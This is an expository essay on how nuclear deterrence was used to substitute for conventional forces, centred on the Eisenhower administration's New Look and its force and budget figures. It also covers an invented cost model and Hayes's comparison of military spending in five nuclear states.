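# Nuclear deterrence as a substitute for conventional forces, and the arms races it produces

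## What it means to replace conventional forces with a nuclear threat

Nuclear substitution means cutting or forgoing conventional forces (troops, ships, aircraft and non-nuclear weapons) because a government expects a nuclear threat to deter the attacks those forces would otherwise deter. The idea took hold in the United States and Western Europe in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union kept a large army in central Europe, the Korean War was showing how much it cost to stop communist armies with soldiers, and the United States had a long lead in atomic weapons.

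NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949, had to plan against that Soviet army. Its first secretary general, Lord Ismay, in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954*, gave the alliance's estimate for 1954: 175 Soviet divisions, 22 of them in East Germany, plus about 80 from the Soviet Union's East European satellites. With thirty days to mobilise, the total could reach 400. (A division is a self-contained formation, in most Western armies of the time somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 soldiers.)

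NATO's planners assumed from the beginning that they were badly outnumbered, and they looked to the atomic bomb to compensate. According to Pedlow's *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*, their first strategic concept, drafted in October 1949, already listed prompt delivery of the bomb among the alliance's military measures. Denmark's defence minister objected to this explicit wording, so the ministers replaced it with "all types of weapons, without exception" and recorded that the change made no difference. At that stage they still wanted large conventional forces as well, and the plan they approved in April 1950 asked for 90 divisions and about 8,000 combat aircraft by 1954.

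Large conventional forces proved hard to pay for. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, NATO governments feared that Western Europe might be next and began to rearm. American forces grew from fewer than 1.5 million people to 3.3 million within a year and to more than 3.6 million in 1953, according to the Air Force historian Herman Wolk in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The “New Look”* (2003). The United States set aside 58 per cent of its 1951–52 budget for defence, according to NATO. In February 1952 the allies met in Lisbon and agreed to have 50 divisions by December, half of them active, NATO records show. The encyclopedia entry *Lisbon Agreement on NATO Force Levels* treats this as the high point of the conventional build-up, though political and economic constraints were already causing European rearmament to falter. Targets were later lowered. Time's *NATO Atomic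 Strategy* reported land forces some 30 per cent below the earlier goal, and said the alliance appeared to meet its objectives because it kept reducing them.

The gap may have been smaller than the estimates suggested. According to a CIA history of the agency's work on Soviet and allied forces, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, complained in 1963 that estimates of the Soviet army were making allies despair of ever having adequate non-nuclear forces. He could not see how the Soviet Union could equip so many good divisions when the United States could not afford half as many. By 1962 the estimate had already fallen from 175 active divisions to about 80 ready for combat and 65 that needed substantial reinforcement first. Some of that drop probably reflects real Soviet cuts in the late 1950s, so it does not prove the 1954 count wrong, but the 1954 count did treat unequal divisions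 as equal.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than they would gain. In deterrence by denial, the defender keeps enough forces in place that an attack looks likely to fail. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to destroy the attacker's cities or industry, even if the attacker can still take the territory. Conventional bombing can punish, and nuclear weapons on a battlefield can deny, but in the early 1950s people mostly thought of armies as the means of denial and nuclear bombers as the means of punishment. Extended deterrence is when a nuclear state promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This is harder than protecting its own territory, because an attacker may doubt that a state would risk its own cities to defend another country.

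Strategic nuclear weapons have the range to strike an opponent's homeland. Tactical nuclear weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for use against military forces in or near a battle. Either kind can substitute for troops. A government that buys tactical weapons hopes to stop an invading army, while one that relies on strategic weapons hopes to convince the opponent that invading isn't worthwhile.

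First use means using nuclear weapons before the opponent has used any. A government that relies on nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack has to threaten first use, because the attacker has not used nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability means that enough nuclear forces would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

A nuclear threat is attractive because a few weapons seem to avoid two limits of conventional forces. *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* (2018) cites the scholar Richard Harknett's point that conventional threats are contestable. The threatened state can outmanoeuvre the defending army, or at least delay it long enough to win something, so war remains "a tempting roll of the dice". Conventional forces also do great damage only in mass, with trained troops, current technology and close cooperation between many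 units, as Leah and Lowther observe in *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017).

Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, objected that an opponent can contest nuclear threats too, by destroying the weapons before they leave the ground. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that if the enemy struck first, a bomber in a heavily protected shelter at its own separate base would have about one chance in a million of surviving. A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A nuclear deterrent therefore costs a good deal more than its bombs, because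 the force fails if it can't do all six.

### The claim and what it assumes

The substitution claim is that a nuclear threat deters the same attack that extra divisions would deter, at lower cost. For this to be true, the nuclear forces a government adds and the smaller conventional force it keeps must together cost less than a conventional force large enough to deter the attack alone, and they must deter it at least as well. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, promised both in a January 1954 speech explaining the New Look, the Eisenhower administration's policy of putting nuclear striking power first and cutting conventional forces. The Air & Space Forces Association quotes his promise of "more basic security at less cost".

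People still make this argument by comparing costs. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of the DOGE*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the $800 million that American tactical nuclear weapons and their delivery systems cost in 2025 with the $182.8 billion that the United States gave Ukraine between February 2022 and December 2024. This sets one year of spending on one class of weapon against almost three years of aid to a country at war, which the United States had no treaty obligation to defend. The comparison shows that wars are expensive, but not that the weapons would have prevented one.

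The argument for saving money by replacing troops with a nuclear threat assumes that the opponent believes the threat, that the threat covers the same dangers as the troops did, that the opponent does not cancel the advantage, and that the government keeps the savings.

A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out may ruin the side that made it. If the attacker can retaliate, a defender who answers an invasion with nuclear weapons invites the destruction of its own cities. Troops already in the attacker's path raise no comparable doubt. Carrying out the threat also means crossing the line between conventional and nuclear war, which strategists call a firebreak. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks* (2013) notes that American administrations since 1961 have tried to rely less on nuclear weapons and to make the taboo against using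 them permanent. That aim is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a threat of first use, because a stronger taboo gives an attacker less reason to believe that anyone will break it.

The assumption that the two tools cover the same dangers fails most plainly for small attacks. A border raid does not justify destroying a capital, and if both sides fear nuclear war, smaller wars may even become safer to start, an idea known as the stability–instability paradox. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, found a less obvious difficulty with a game-theoretic model. A defender decides how heavily to arm, which fixes *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to go after some asset, and the defender decides whether to fight or let it go. Any war between them runs a steady risk, *n*, of slipping by accident into a nuclear exchange. To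 deter the challenger, *p* must clear two thresholds:

- The challenger must expect to lose by fighting: *p* ≥ α*v*<sub>C</sub> / (*c*<sub>C</sub> + *nN*<sub>C</sub>).
- The defender must be willing to fight: *p* ≥ 1 − α*v*<sub>D</sub> / (*c*<sub>D</sub> + *nN*<sub>D</sub>).

Here *v* is what the asset is worth to each side, *c* the rate of loss from conventional war, *N* the loss from a nuclear exchange, and α a measure of how quickly wars end by conventional means. The subscripts mark the challenger and the defender.

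A higher *n* makes both sides fear war more. This lowers the challenger's threshold but raises the defender's, because a defender who would rather give way than fight cannot deter a challenge. Which effect matters depends on which threshold is higher. Where both sides value the asset greatly, as with West Germany, the challenger's threshold is usually higher, so nuclear risk lets the defender manage with fewer troops. Where neither side values it much, which Schram suggests was true of many Cold War crises outside Europe, the defender needs more troops than it would without nuclear weapons. Schram therefore calls nuclear threats and conventional forces "imperfect substitutes".

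In the model, only the defender can arm, and neither side can deliberately launch a nuclear strike over the asset, so it does not represent a literal threat to answer an invasion with all-out bombing. It better fits a situation in which both sides have second-strike capability and neither would start a nuclear war on purpose.

How long any advantage lasts depends on the rival's response. The Cato Institute (2013) judged nuclear weapons a cheap and sustainable way to protect allies, at least while the Soviet arsenal stayed small and vulnerable to an American strike. The Soviet Union could change both conditions. Wohlstetter pointed out that once the rival has missiles, a defender who spreads its bombers out must build, maintain and run each extra base, while the attacker needs only one more weapon to hit it.

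A government can disband divisions and spend the savings on bombers, warning systems and protected bases. Whether a government did so is a question about its budget, and depends partly on what it was trying to do.

### Three aims that are easily confused

A government that replaces conventional forces with a nuclear threat may want to spend less on defence in total. It may want to spend less on troops, even if the savings go to aircraft and missiles. Or it may want to offset a stronger army, whatever the effect on its budget.

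Replacing conventional forces with a nuclear threat can serve different aims, and a policy that meets one may fail another. If a bomber programme absorbs all the money saved on the army, a finance minister who wanted lower total spending will consider the policy a failure, while an air force general may consider it a success. A state facing a much larger neighbour may add nuclear weapons without cutting its army, and still say truthfully that they spared it a larger army it could never have afforded. This saving does not appear in the accounts because it is measured against an army that never existed.

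Whether American forces shrank after the Korean War depends on the baseline. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, they never fell below 2.5 million people between the end of that war and the build-up for Vietnam in 1965. This was well below the wartime peak of 3.6 million in 1953, which suggests a large cut, but about a million more than in June 1950, on the eve of the war, which suggests a permanent expansion.

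### Arms races and the spread of the bomb

An arms race is a build-up in which rivals enlarge or improve their forces in response to, or in anticipation of, each other's actions. An arsenal can also grow because military services compete for money or because a new weapon becomes available, so the warhead count alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Growth in an existing arsenal, sometimes called vertical proliferation, is different from proliferation in the ordinary sense, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The two do not necessarily rise and fall together. Leah and Lowther point out that North Korea pursued a bomb even as the United States and Russia cut their arsenals by about 90 per cent after the Cold War. They also cite the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who found no clear relationship between American nuclear posture and other states' decisions to acquire nuclear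 weapons.

Leah and Lowther argue that a weaker state more often fears the conventional force it might actually have to fight. A state that cannot match a rival's army, or can match it only by ruining itself, has the same reason to want the bomb that NATO had in 1949. They give Pakistan's position against India and North Korea's against the United States as examples. Iraq is a stranger case because the bomb was also supposed to clear the way for a conventional war. Saddam Hussein wanted it partly for prestige and partly to deter Israel and Iran, but he also reasoned that an Arab bomb would cancel Israel's nuclear threat and so "make the conventional armies fight without using the atom".

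Conventional inferiority is not enough to make a state build nuclear weapons, since most states with stronger neighbours have never built them. Leah and Lowther offer cases rather than a systematic comparison. They also expect abolishing nuclear weapons to bring larger standing armies and higher defence spending. That follows if nuclear weapons have been substituting for troops, but if governments kept the troops anyway, they would have much less to replace.

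## How the New Look traded troops for warheads

In April 1950, two months before the Korean War, officials from the State and Defense Departments gave President Harry Truman NSC 68, a secret paper urging a much larger military budget. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South, then rearmed quickly. By the end of 1952 the United States had 3.5 million people in uniform, according to Watson's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1953-1954* (1998), an official history. The Army and Navy had nearly reached their authorised size. The Air Force had 98 wings (units of roughly 30 to 75 aircraft) and wanted 143.

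Truman's last budget, for fiscal 1954 (July 1953 to June 1954), would have expanded the armed forces to 3.65 million people and spent about $45 billion on them. He expected military spending to peak at that level and later fall to between $35 billion and $40 billion a year. But the day before he left office, his officials sent him another review, NSC 141, which called for more air defence, civil defence and foreign aid. Dwight Eisenhower, who inherited the review, put the extra cost at around $20 billion.

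Eisenhower had campaigned on "security and solvency" and thought better management could deliver both. Watson finds nothing in his campaign speeches about relying more on atomic weapons, although the British government had already adopted the idea in 1952. Eisenhower first tried to save money with an ordinary budget cut. In March 1953 his budget director, Joseph Dodge, suggested cutting military spending by $4.3 billion in fiscal 1954 and $9.4 billion in fiscal 1955. The services replied that this would shrink the Army from 20 divisions to 12 and the Air Force to 79 wings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the service heads who advise the president, called the cuts a grave threat to the country and its allies.

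In the spring of 1953, Eisenhower gave up on balancing the budget by 1955 and settled for smaller cuts. The Air Force lost the most, with its request for new money falling from $16.8 billion to $11.7 billion, while the Army, still fighting in Korea, got an increase. The administration was cutting the service that would carry most of the bombs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it took office with a plan to substitute nuclear weapons for conventional forces.

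### Project Solarium and the new Chiefs

In May 1953 Eisenhower and several advisers met in the White House sunroom, the solarium, and agreed to have three teams each argue for a different strategy towards the Soviet Union. The teams reported on 16 July, and Watson summarises their cases:

- Task Force A, under the diplomat George Kennan, defended containment, the existing policy of stopping communism from spreading. It wanted stronger alliances and accepted that costs would rise at first, on the ground that "The United States can afford to survive".
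- Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack, wanted to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and warn that any military advance across it would mean general war, in which the United States would use its full power wherever necessary. The team expected atomic weapons to provide the military basis for this threat.
- Task Force C, under Vice Admiral R. L. Conolly, wanted to break up the Soviet bloc through subversion, pressure and the threat of force. It put the cost at $60 billion a year in fiscal 1954 and 1955, falling to $45 billion by 1958.

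McCormack's proposal comes closest to massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional attack with large-scale nuclear strikes. His team thought a single clear strategy would let the services build their forces more efficiently, but did not promise lower spending. On 30 July the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior officials for foreign and defence policy, ordered a new policy paper combining the three proposals. The paper kept military strength and alliances at the centre, and added McCormack's idea of naming the areas where a Soviet advance would mean war and some of Conolly's aggressive measures, but none of this solved the budget problem.

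Eisenhower had meanwhile replaced most of the Joint Chiefs. Admiral Arthur Radford became chairman, General Matthew Ridgway took over the Army, Admiral Robert Carney the Navy and General Nathan Twining the Air Force. Before they took office, he asked them to take a fresh look at strategy with "a really austere basis" in mind. They finished the review in August on the navy secretary's yacht.

The new Chiefs' report offered no quick savings. They warned that an across-the-board cut would reduce security by almost as much as it reduced the budget. Instead they proposed to reverse existing priorities by putting defense of the American homeland and the ability to retaliate ahead of stationing troops abroad. Soldiers cost less to keep at home, and the Army could disband some of the returning units. The Chiefs also asked for a clear public policy on using atomic weapons. Ridgway and Carney soon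 told the Council that they had endorsed the change in priorities only as something to study. Carney added that, with enough money and men, he would rather enlarge the forces than rearrange them.

### Why the Chiefs needed permission to plan on nuclear weapons

On 2 October 1953 the Chiefs sent the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, their force proposals for fiscal 1955. They asked for 3.51 million people, about as many as the country already had. According to Watson, they said they saw no justification for a large change because the government had not reduced its foreign commitments, the threat had not diminished, and there had been "no new decisions" about the use of atomic weapons.

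Five days later, on 7 October, the Council argued about whether the country could sustain its defense spending. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), one side holds that the United States must put security first, whatever it costs. The Treasury and the Budget Bureau reply that a weakened economy is a second threat, alongside the Soviet one. Eisenhower worried more about how long the spending would continue than about any single year's bill. He said Americans would make sacrifices voluntarily for two or three years, but not indefinitely. After that the government would need compulsory controls on the economy, which would change the way of life it was trying to defend. He remarked that the United States could defeat the whole world if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system.

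Dulles, the secretary of state, objected that nobody had estimated what an adequate defence would cost. He also asked why only defence faced drastic cuts when the government spent $2 billion a year supporting farm prices. Wilson said that the American standard of living had never been higher, so it was foolish to insist that the country could spend no more. Their objections had merit, since the National Security Council (1953) conceded in the policy paper it finally adopted that nobody could determine in advance the level of spending at which serious economic damage would begin. Eisenhower had no calculation to support his fear of such damage, which was a judgement about risk over decades.

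On 13 October, Wilson presented a preliminary budget of $43 billion, against a target of $40 billion, and the Council members who wanted savings objected at once. Radford told them that he and his colleagues could not in good conscience propose smaller forces under existing conditions. He then offered a way out, suggesting that they might be able to if the Council clearly authorised them to assume that the United States would use nuclear weapons immediately in case of war.

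Wilson gave the authorisation three days later, in a directive telling the Chiefs to assume that American forces would use atomic weapons "whenever it is of military advantage to do so". Until then, as Watson explains, the services had to prepare for several kinds of war, conventional and atomic, limited and general. If the president might withhold the bomb, they needed enough troops to fight without it. Once they could assume its use, they no longer had to buy forces for a large conventional war, and they could count each bomb as firepower that would otherwise have required soldiers, guns and shells.

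Eisenhower had reasoned the same way during the Korean War. According to a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper, "dollar-wise", than conventional ones against enemy dugouts, especially given the cost of shipping ammunition from the United States to the front.

Ridgway rejected the reasoning. He argued that new weapons were more complex and so needed more people to operate and maintain them. He also thought it unwise to cut the Army before the weapons had arrived. Wilson's directive included both the nuclear assumption and an estimate of 2.5 to 3 million people for the armed forces. Ridgway later told Congress that the resulting plan was a directed verdict, because the Chiefs had started from fixed ceilings on men and money. The ceilings probably determined the size of the cuts. The nuclear assumption gave the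 Chiefs a military reason to agree to the cuts, and they had not had one on 2 October.

### The argument over "emphasis"

The Council met on 29 October to settle the text of the new policy. The draft called for a strong military posture "with emphasis on" the ability to inflict massive retaliatory damage. The Chiefs wanted a posture that would "include" this emphasis. Eisenhower called the dispute highly academic, but that day's minutes (National Security Council, 1953) show his colleagues treating it as a decision about which forces to pay for.

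Carney argued that setting such a priority would change the make-up of the armed forces, and that this could not begin while their commitments stayed the same. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, asked "with some heat" when the time would come. Carney replied that it would come when you change our commitments. Dulles lost patience. The United States had promised to go to war if someone attacked a NATO country, he said, but had never promised to keep a particular number of troops in Europe. He added that if the Soviet Union attacked Norway, the United States would more likely retaliate elsewhere than fight in Norway.

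Carney and Dulles meant different things by a commitment. Carney was thinking of denial, which in Norway meant holding territory, and a bomber in Nebraska cannot replace a division there for that purpose. Dulles was thinking of punishing the attacker, which the bomber may do better. The case for smaller forces depended on accepting Dulles's version.

Carney warned against putting "all our eggs in one basket", and Wilson backed the Chiefs. Humphrey replied that accepting their wording would mean abandoning any attempt at a radically new military policy. Eisenhower sided with Humphrey on the wording. He said that deterring war was even more important than winning one, and that nothing deterred war as well as retaliatory striking power. He therefore argued that the government should keep a "minimum respectable posture of defense" and emphasise its ability to retaliate.

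Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, then asked whether the record should note the Defense Department's dissent. Eisenhower answered "with considerable warmth" that he would tolerate no such notice. He said the Chiefs were his advisers and he made the decisions. But he allowed the department to raise the paragraph again if it later proved harmful, and the Council recorded that instead. He also reminded Humphrey that nobody could change such a large military establishment quickly. Dulles expected the shift to take two or three years.

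Eisenhower approved the paper the next day as NSC 162/2. In it the National Security Council stated that, if fighting broke out, nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions", and kept this sentence secret. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, reported that the State and Defense Departments interpreted it differently. Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”*, quotes a clearer 1956 restatement, under which the services would integrate nuclear weapons with their other weapons but the president would authorise their use. The Chiefs could plan on using nuclear weapons, but had no guarantee that a president would authorise this. If he refused, they would have to fight with forces they had reduced on the assumption that he would agree.

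When it adopted the strategy of retaliation, the Council also knew that the threat would probably lose force. It predicted that once both sides had plenty of atomic weapons, neither would want to start a general war, and the threat of one would become harder to use against local aggression.

### The December programme and Dulles's speech

A committee under Lieutenant General Frank Everest worked out what forces the policy required. Its Army members proposed 14 divisions, 799 ships and 120 wings for 1957. The Navy and Marine members wanted 12 divisions, 1,093 ships and 127 wings, and the Air Force members wanted 12 divisions, 904 ships and 137 wings. Each group proposed more for its own service than the others did, but all of them let the Air Force grow. According to Watson, the Chiefs then settled the dispute by raising the manpower total slightly, which gave each service almost everything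 it had requested for itself. They agreed on 14 divisions, 1,030 ships, 137 wings and 2.815 million people by June 1957, at about $33 billion a year.

Eisenhower and the Council approved the programme on 16 December, along with a fiscal 1955 budget as its first instalment. In January the president told Congress that the Chiefs had unanimously recommended the programme behind the budget. The Chiefs had done so, although Ridgway based his approval on stated assumptions, but nobody had submitted the budget itself or that year's force levels to them.

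Dulles explained the policy to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 12 January 1954, in a speech quoted by the Air & Space Forces Association. He argued that if the enemy could choose the time, place and method of war, and the United States always answered on the spot, American forces had to be ready to fight "in the Arctic and in the tropics", with old weapons and new. The administration had decided instead to rely mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". This allowed "a selection of military means instead of a multiplication of means". Radford had argued in October that a country that chooses how to fight can buy fewer kinds of forces, and Dulles now presented that argument as a principle of foreign policy.

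Leading Democrats objected that the policy would turn every conflict into a nuclear one. Dulles replied that deterrence also needed "the flexibility and the facilities which make various responses available". Radford said in March that a country able only to launch a massive atomic attack could become a prisoner of its own military posture. Both qualifications were sensible, but flexible forces cost money, and the budget was shrinking.

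### What happened to the forces and the money

The 1957 goals did not survive unchanged. When France's position in Indochina collapsed in 1954, the administration paused its plans to bring troops home from the Far East, and the Army asked for 28 divisions and 1.35 million soldiers. Eisenhower refused in December and told the services to reach the 1957 manpower total a year early. After Ridgway appealed, he raised the 1956 ceiling by 35,000. The actual figures, from Watson, ended up below even the original total:

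| | June 1953, actual | June 1957, goal set in December 1953 | June 1956, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Army personnel | 1,533,815 | 1,000,000 | 1,025,778 |
| Navy personnel | 794,440 | 650,000 | 669,925 |
| Marine Corps personnel | 249,219 | 190,000 | 200,780 |
| Air Force personnel | 977,593 | 975,000 | 909,958 |
| Total personnel | 3,555,067 | 2,815,000 | 2,806,441 |
| Army divisions | 20 | 14 | 18 |
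| Active Navy ships | 1,129 | 1,030 | 973 |
| Marine divisions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Air Force wings | about 106 | 137 | 131 |

The armed forces shrank by about 749,000 people in three years, and the Army accounted for 508,000 of them. The Air Force added about 25 wings while its personnel fell. The Navy cut mainly amphibious and support vessels, so its number of warships barely changed (409 in 1953 and 404 in 1956).

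The Army lost a third of its soldiers, but its division count fell only from 20 in 1953 to a planned 18 in 1956, partly because the later count included training divisions and the earlier one did not. Three of the 18 trained recruits, and two were "static" divisions tied to fixed duties in places such as the Caribbean and the Pacific Northwest. That left 13 that the Army could send to a war.

Manpower totals also vary with the date and the method. The Air & Space Forces Association gives a wartime peak of more than 3.6 million. That is higher than any of Watson's actual counts but close to the 3,607,154 that Truman had authorised for mid-1953, so it may be a planned figure. Further cuts after 1956 brought the total down to about 2.5 million by 1960. The association's average for 1953 to 1965 is 2.8 million.

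Budgets come in two versions. New authority is what Congress allows a department to commit, sometimes for equipment it will pay for years later. Spending is what the department pays out in a given year. In billions of dollars, with each service's share in brackets, spending went as follows:

| | Fiscal 1953, actual | Fiscal 1955, planned | Fiscal 1955, actual | Fiscal 1956, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
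| Army | 16.6 (38%) | 10.2 (27%) | 8.9 (25%) | 8.7 (24%) |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 11.6 (27%) | 10.5 (28%) | 9.7 (27%) | 9.7 (27%) |
| Air Force | 15.2 (35%) | 16.2 (43%) | 16.4 (46%) | 16.7 (47%) |
| Other | 0.4 (1%) | 0.7 (2%) | 0.5 (1%) | 0.6 (2%) |
| Total | 43.9 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 35.8 |

Annual military spending fell by $8.1 billion between fiscal 1953 and 1956, and Army spending fell by $7.9 billion. Some of that drop came from the end of the Korean War, in which the Army had done most of the fighting. The shift towards the Air Force also looks smaller in new spending authority, where its share was already 44 per cent in fiscal 1953, dropped to 33 per cent after Eisenhower's first cuts, and reached 47 per cent in 1956. Truman had been paying for a big Army while ordering a big Air Force, and Eisenhower shrank the Army but kept much of the planned Air Force.

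Summaries of the New Look often give a defence budget of about $50 billion in 1953 and an average of about $34 billion afterwards. Comparing these figures exaggerates the fall. The $50 billion is higher than the Defense Department's own total, whether measured by new authority ($47.0 billion) or spending ($43.9 billion), and probably includes related programmes such as foreign military aid and atomic energy. The $34 billion is closer to the department's average new authority for fiscal 1954 to 1956 ($32.4 billion) than to its average spending ($37.2 billion). The department's totals leave out part of what the government paid to replace troops with warheads, because it budgeted for atomic energy, including warhead production, separately.

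The nuclear force also needed many people. At the end of 1953, Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range bombers, had almost 160,000 people at 39 bases, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. They supported 514 B-47 and B-36 bombers, 500 tankers and more than 200 fighters.

### What allies, reserves and covert action had to supply

Some attacks would not warrant sending bombers, and in NSC 162/2 the National Security Council expected allies to supply most of the ground forces against local aggression. Planners counted on 12 West German divisions, which Ridgway called indispensable, and the Army agreed to shrink to 14 divisions only on the assumption that Japan would have eight by 1957. West Germany and Japan had yet to raise these divisions. Even with the planned German forces, the Council expected a full-scale Soviet attack to capture a considerable part of Western Europe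 at first, so atomic retaliation remained the main deterrent there.

American troops in Europe were harder to remove than the strategy implied. Most members of the Everest committee wanted to cut the five divisions there to three by 1957, but its Army members refused to set a figure, and European governments feared any withdrawal. Eisenhower had described the divisions as a temporary emergency measure, but he also said that pulling them out abruptly would destroy European morale.

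The Council wanted to use covert action to discredit the Soviet Union, weaken communist parties abroad and stir up trouble between communist governments without sending an army. The CIA had already helped to overthrow the government of Iran in August 1953, and it did the same in Guatemala in 1954. Such operations could change a government cheaply but could not stop an invasion.

The plan relied on a strategic reserve, a force of active units based in the United States and ready to go wherever a local army needed help. Part-time reservists would follow in a longer war. Eisenhower argued in January 1955 that the country could keep a smaller standing force and rely more on reservists, because it could transport only a limited number of troops early in a war. Two months later, according to Watson, the Joint Chiefs reported that the strategic reserve did not exist and that the reservists were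 not ready.

The services were also cutting troop transport. The Navy planned to go from 223 amphibious ships in 1954 to 151 in 1956, which would reduce the force it could land from two divisions to one and a third. The Air Force lowered its goal for troop-carrier wings from 17 to 11. It said it could not prepare for every kind of war within its budget, and that its programme was "oriented primarily to the requirements for general war".

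## Whether nuclear reliance saves money

An economist would treat the choice between warheads and troops like a factory's choice between machines and workers. Suppose a government's security, *S*, depends on what it spends each year on nuclear forces, *N*, and on conventional forces, *C*. It wants to reach a target level, *S*₀, for the least money:

minimise *N* + *C*, subject to *S*(*N*, *C*) ≥ *S*₀

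Extra spending on either force normally adds less and less. If a dollar buys more security when spent on warheads than on troops, the government can move money from troops to warheads, stay equally safe and spend less overall. It should keep going until the last dollar adds the same amount either way:

∂*S*/∂*N* = ∂*S*/∂*C*

Past that point, each dollar it takes from the army costs more than a dollar to replace.

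The following numbers are invented. A country fears an invasion and needs 50 points of security to deter it. Spending *N* billion dollars a year on nuclear forces and *C* billion on troops gives it 6√*N* + 8√*C* points. With troops alone, it would have to spend about $39 billion a year. The cheapest mix is $16 billion on troops, for 32 points, and $9 billion on nuclear forces, for the other 18. At that point, another billion dollars would add about one point whichever force received it. The mix costs $25 billion a year, about $14 billion less than troops alone.

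The country saves this money only because both forces deter the same invasion. If it instead needed its 50 points against border raids and an insurgency, which nuclear weapons do not deter, it would have to spend $39 billion on troops. If it also feared nuclear blackmail, and only a nuclear force worth 18 points could deter that, it would have to spend the $9 billion on that force as well.

Many countries are somewhere in between. If a country needs 40 points against the raids and 50 against the invasion, it needs a $25 billion army for the raids. That army also supplies 40 of the 50 points needed against the invasion, and nuclear forces can supply the last 10 for $2.8 billion.

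| Invented example, $ billion a year | Conventional | Nuclear | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invasion only, troops alone | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Invasion only, cheapest mix | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Invasion and smaller raids, cheapest mix | 25 | 2.8 | 27.8 |
| Raids and nuclear blackmail, no overlap | 39 | 9 | 48 |

The formula understates the cost of nuclear weapons in one respect, because it assumes a country can buy a small amount of nuclear security for a small amount of money. A new nuclear state has to pay for reactors or enrichment plants, laboratories and tests before it has a single weapon. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) therefore separates capital costs from running costs in its estimate for Pakistan's programme, and lists components from uranium mining to delivery systems and decommissioning. In the invented example, fixed costs of more than $14 billion a year would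 eliminate the largest saving. The United States had already paid many of these costs by 1953, so Eisenhower's officials could compare the cost of troops with the price of additional bombs, which favoured nuclear weapons much more than the comparison facing a state that starts from nothing.

Nobody can measure *S* directly, so researchers have looked at what happened to military budgets instead.

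### Hayes's test of five nuclear states

Hayes (1974), in *The Effects of Nuclear Proliferation*, complained that scholars knew how officials had expected nuclear weapons to affect their budgets but had never checked the actual effect. He collected military spending figures for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China from 1949 to 1970 and measured spending as a total in constant prices, an amount per head, a yearly rate of change and a share of gross national product (GNP).

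Hayes divided each country's record into the years before it decided to build a bomb, the years of development before its first successful test, and the years afterwards, and separated wartime from peacetime. He compared each country mainly with its own past because the countries' accounts, technology and ambitions differed too much for direct comparison. Three of the five had no pre-nuclear years in the data, because the United States and the Soviet Union had tested bombs by 1949 and Britain was already building one. Only France and China therefore allow a full before-and-after comparison.

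| | Nuclear status or context | Average yearly spending, $ billion | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| France, 1951–54 | Before the decision to build | 3.26 | 8.05% |
| France, 1963–70 | Independent force | 4.44 | 4.91% |
| Britain, 1954–57 | Seeking an independent force | 4.97 | 7.93% |
| Britain, 1963–70 | Relying on American technology | 4.83 | 5.52% |
| China, 1957–60 | Development with Soviet help | 2.71 | 3.04% |
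| China, 1965–70 | Seeking an independent force | 6.92 | 6.52% |
| United States, 1951–53 | Korean War | 48.4 | 12.54% |
| United States, 1954–60 | Peace | 46.1 | 10.12% |
| United States, 1964–65 | Peace | 48.7 | 7.84% |

The Chinese figures are in 1970 dollars and the rest in 1960 dollars.

French military spending rose by 36 per cent between 1951–54 and 1963–70, and spending per head rose from $75 to $90. Its share of GNP fell by almost two-fifths because the French economy, on these figures, had grown to about 2.2 times its earlier size. If France had frozen its spending at the 1951–54 level, the share would have dropped to about 3.6 per cent. The falling share therefore shows that France could more easily afford higher spending, not that spending fell. The share had also begun to fall before France had the bomb. It averaged 6.95 per cent in 1955–59, when France had not yet tested a nuclear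 weapon and was fighting a war in Algeria.

Britain's share fell too, but its spending in 1963–70 was only about 3 per cent lower than in 1954–57. Hayes used the British record to examine the narrower question of how much it cost to build nuclear forces independently. From 1958 Britain increasingly left expensive research to the United States, and its average spending over the next five years was 7 per cent lower than in 1954–57. If American help explains that drop, Britain saved money because an ally paid some of the costs, and the saving is not evidence that warheads are cheaper than troops.

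Chinese costs rose on all four measures. China's programme looked cheap until 1960, while the Soviet Union was helping. Once China continued alone, its spending grew by 10 to 14 per cent a year and more than doubled as a share of GNP. By then China was also quarrelling with the Soviet Union, which probably forced it to keep a large army.

American military spending in 1954–60, which covers most of the New Look, averaged only 5 per cent less than during the Korean War and was still 2.7 times the 1949–50 level. Soviet military spending, by one of the two estimates Hayes used, roughly tripled between 1950–52 and 1966–69. Its share of GNP moved with international tension, falling from 14.3 per cent in 1952 to 9.5 per cent in 1960 and rising to 12.8 per cent in 1969.

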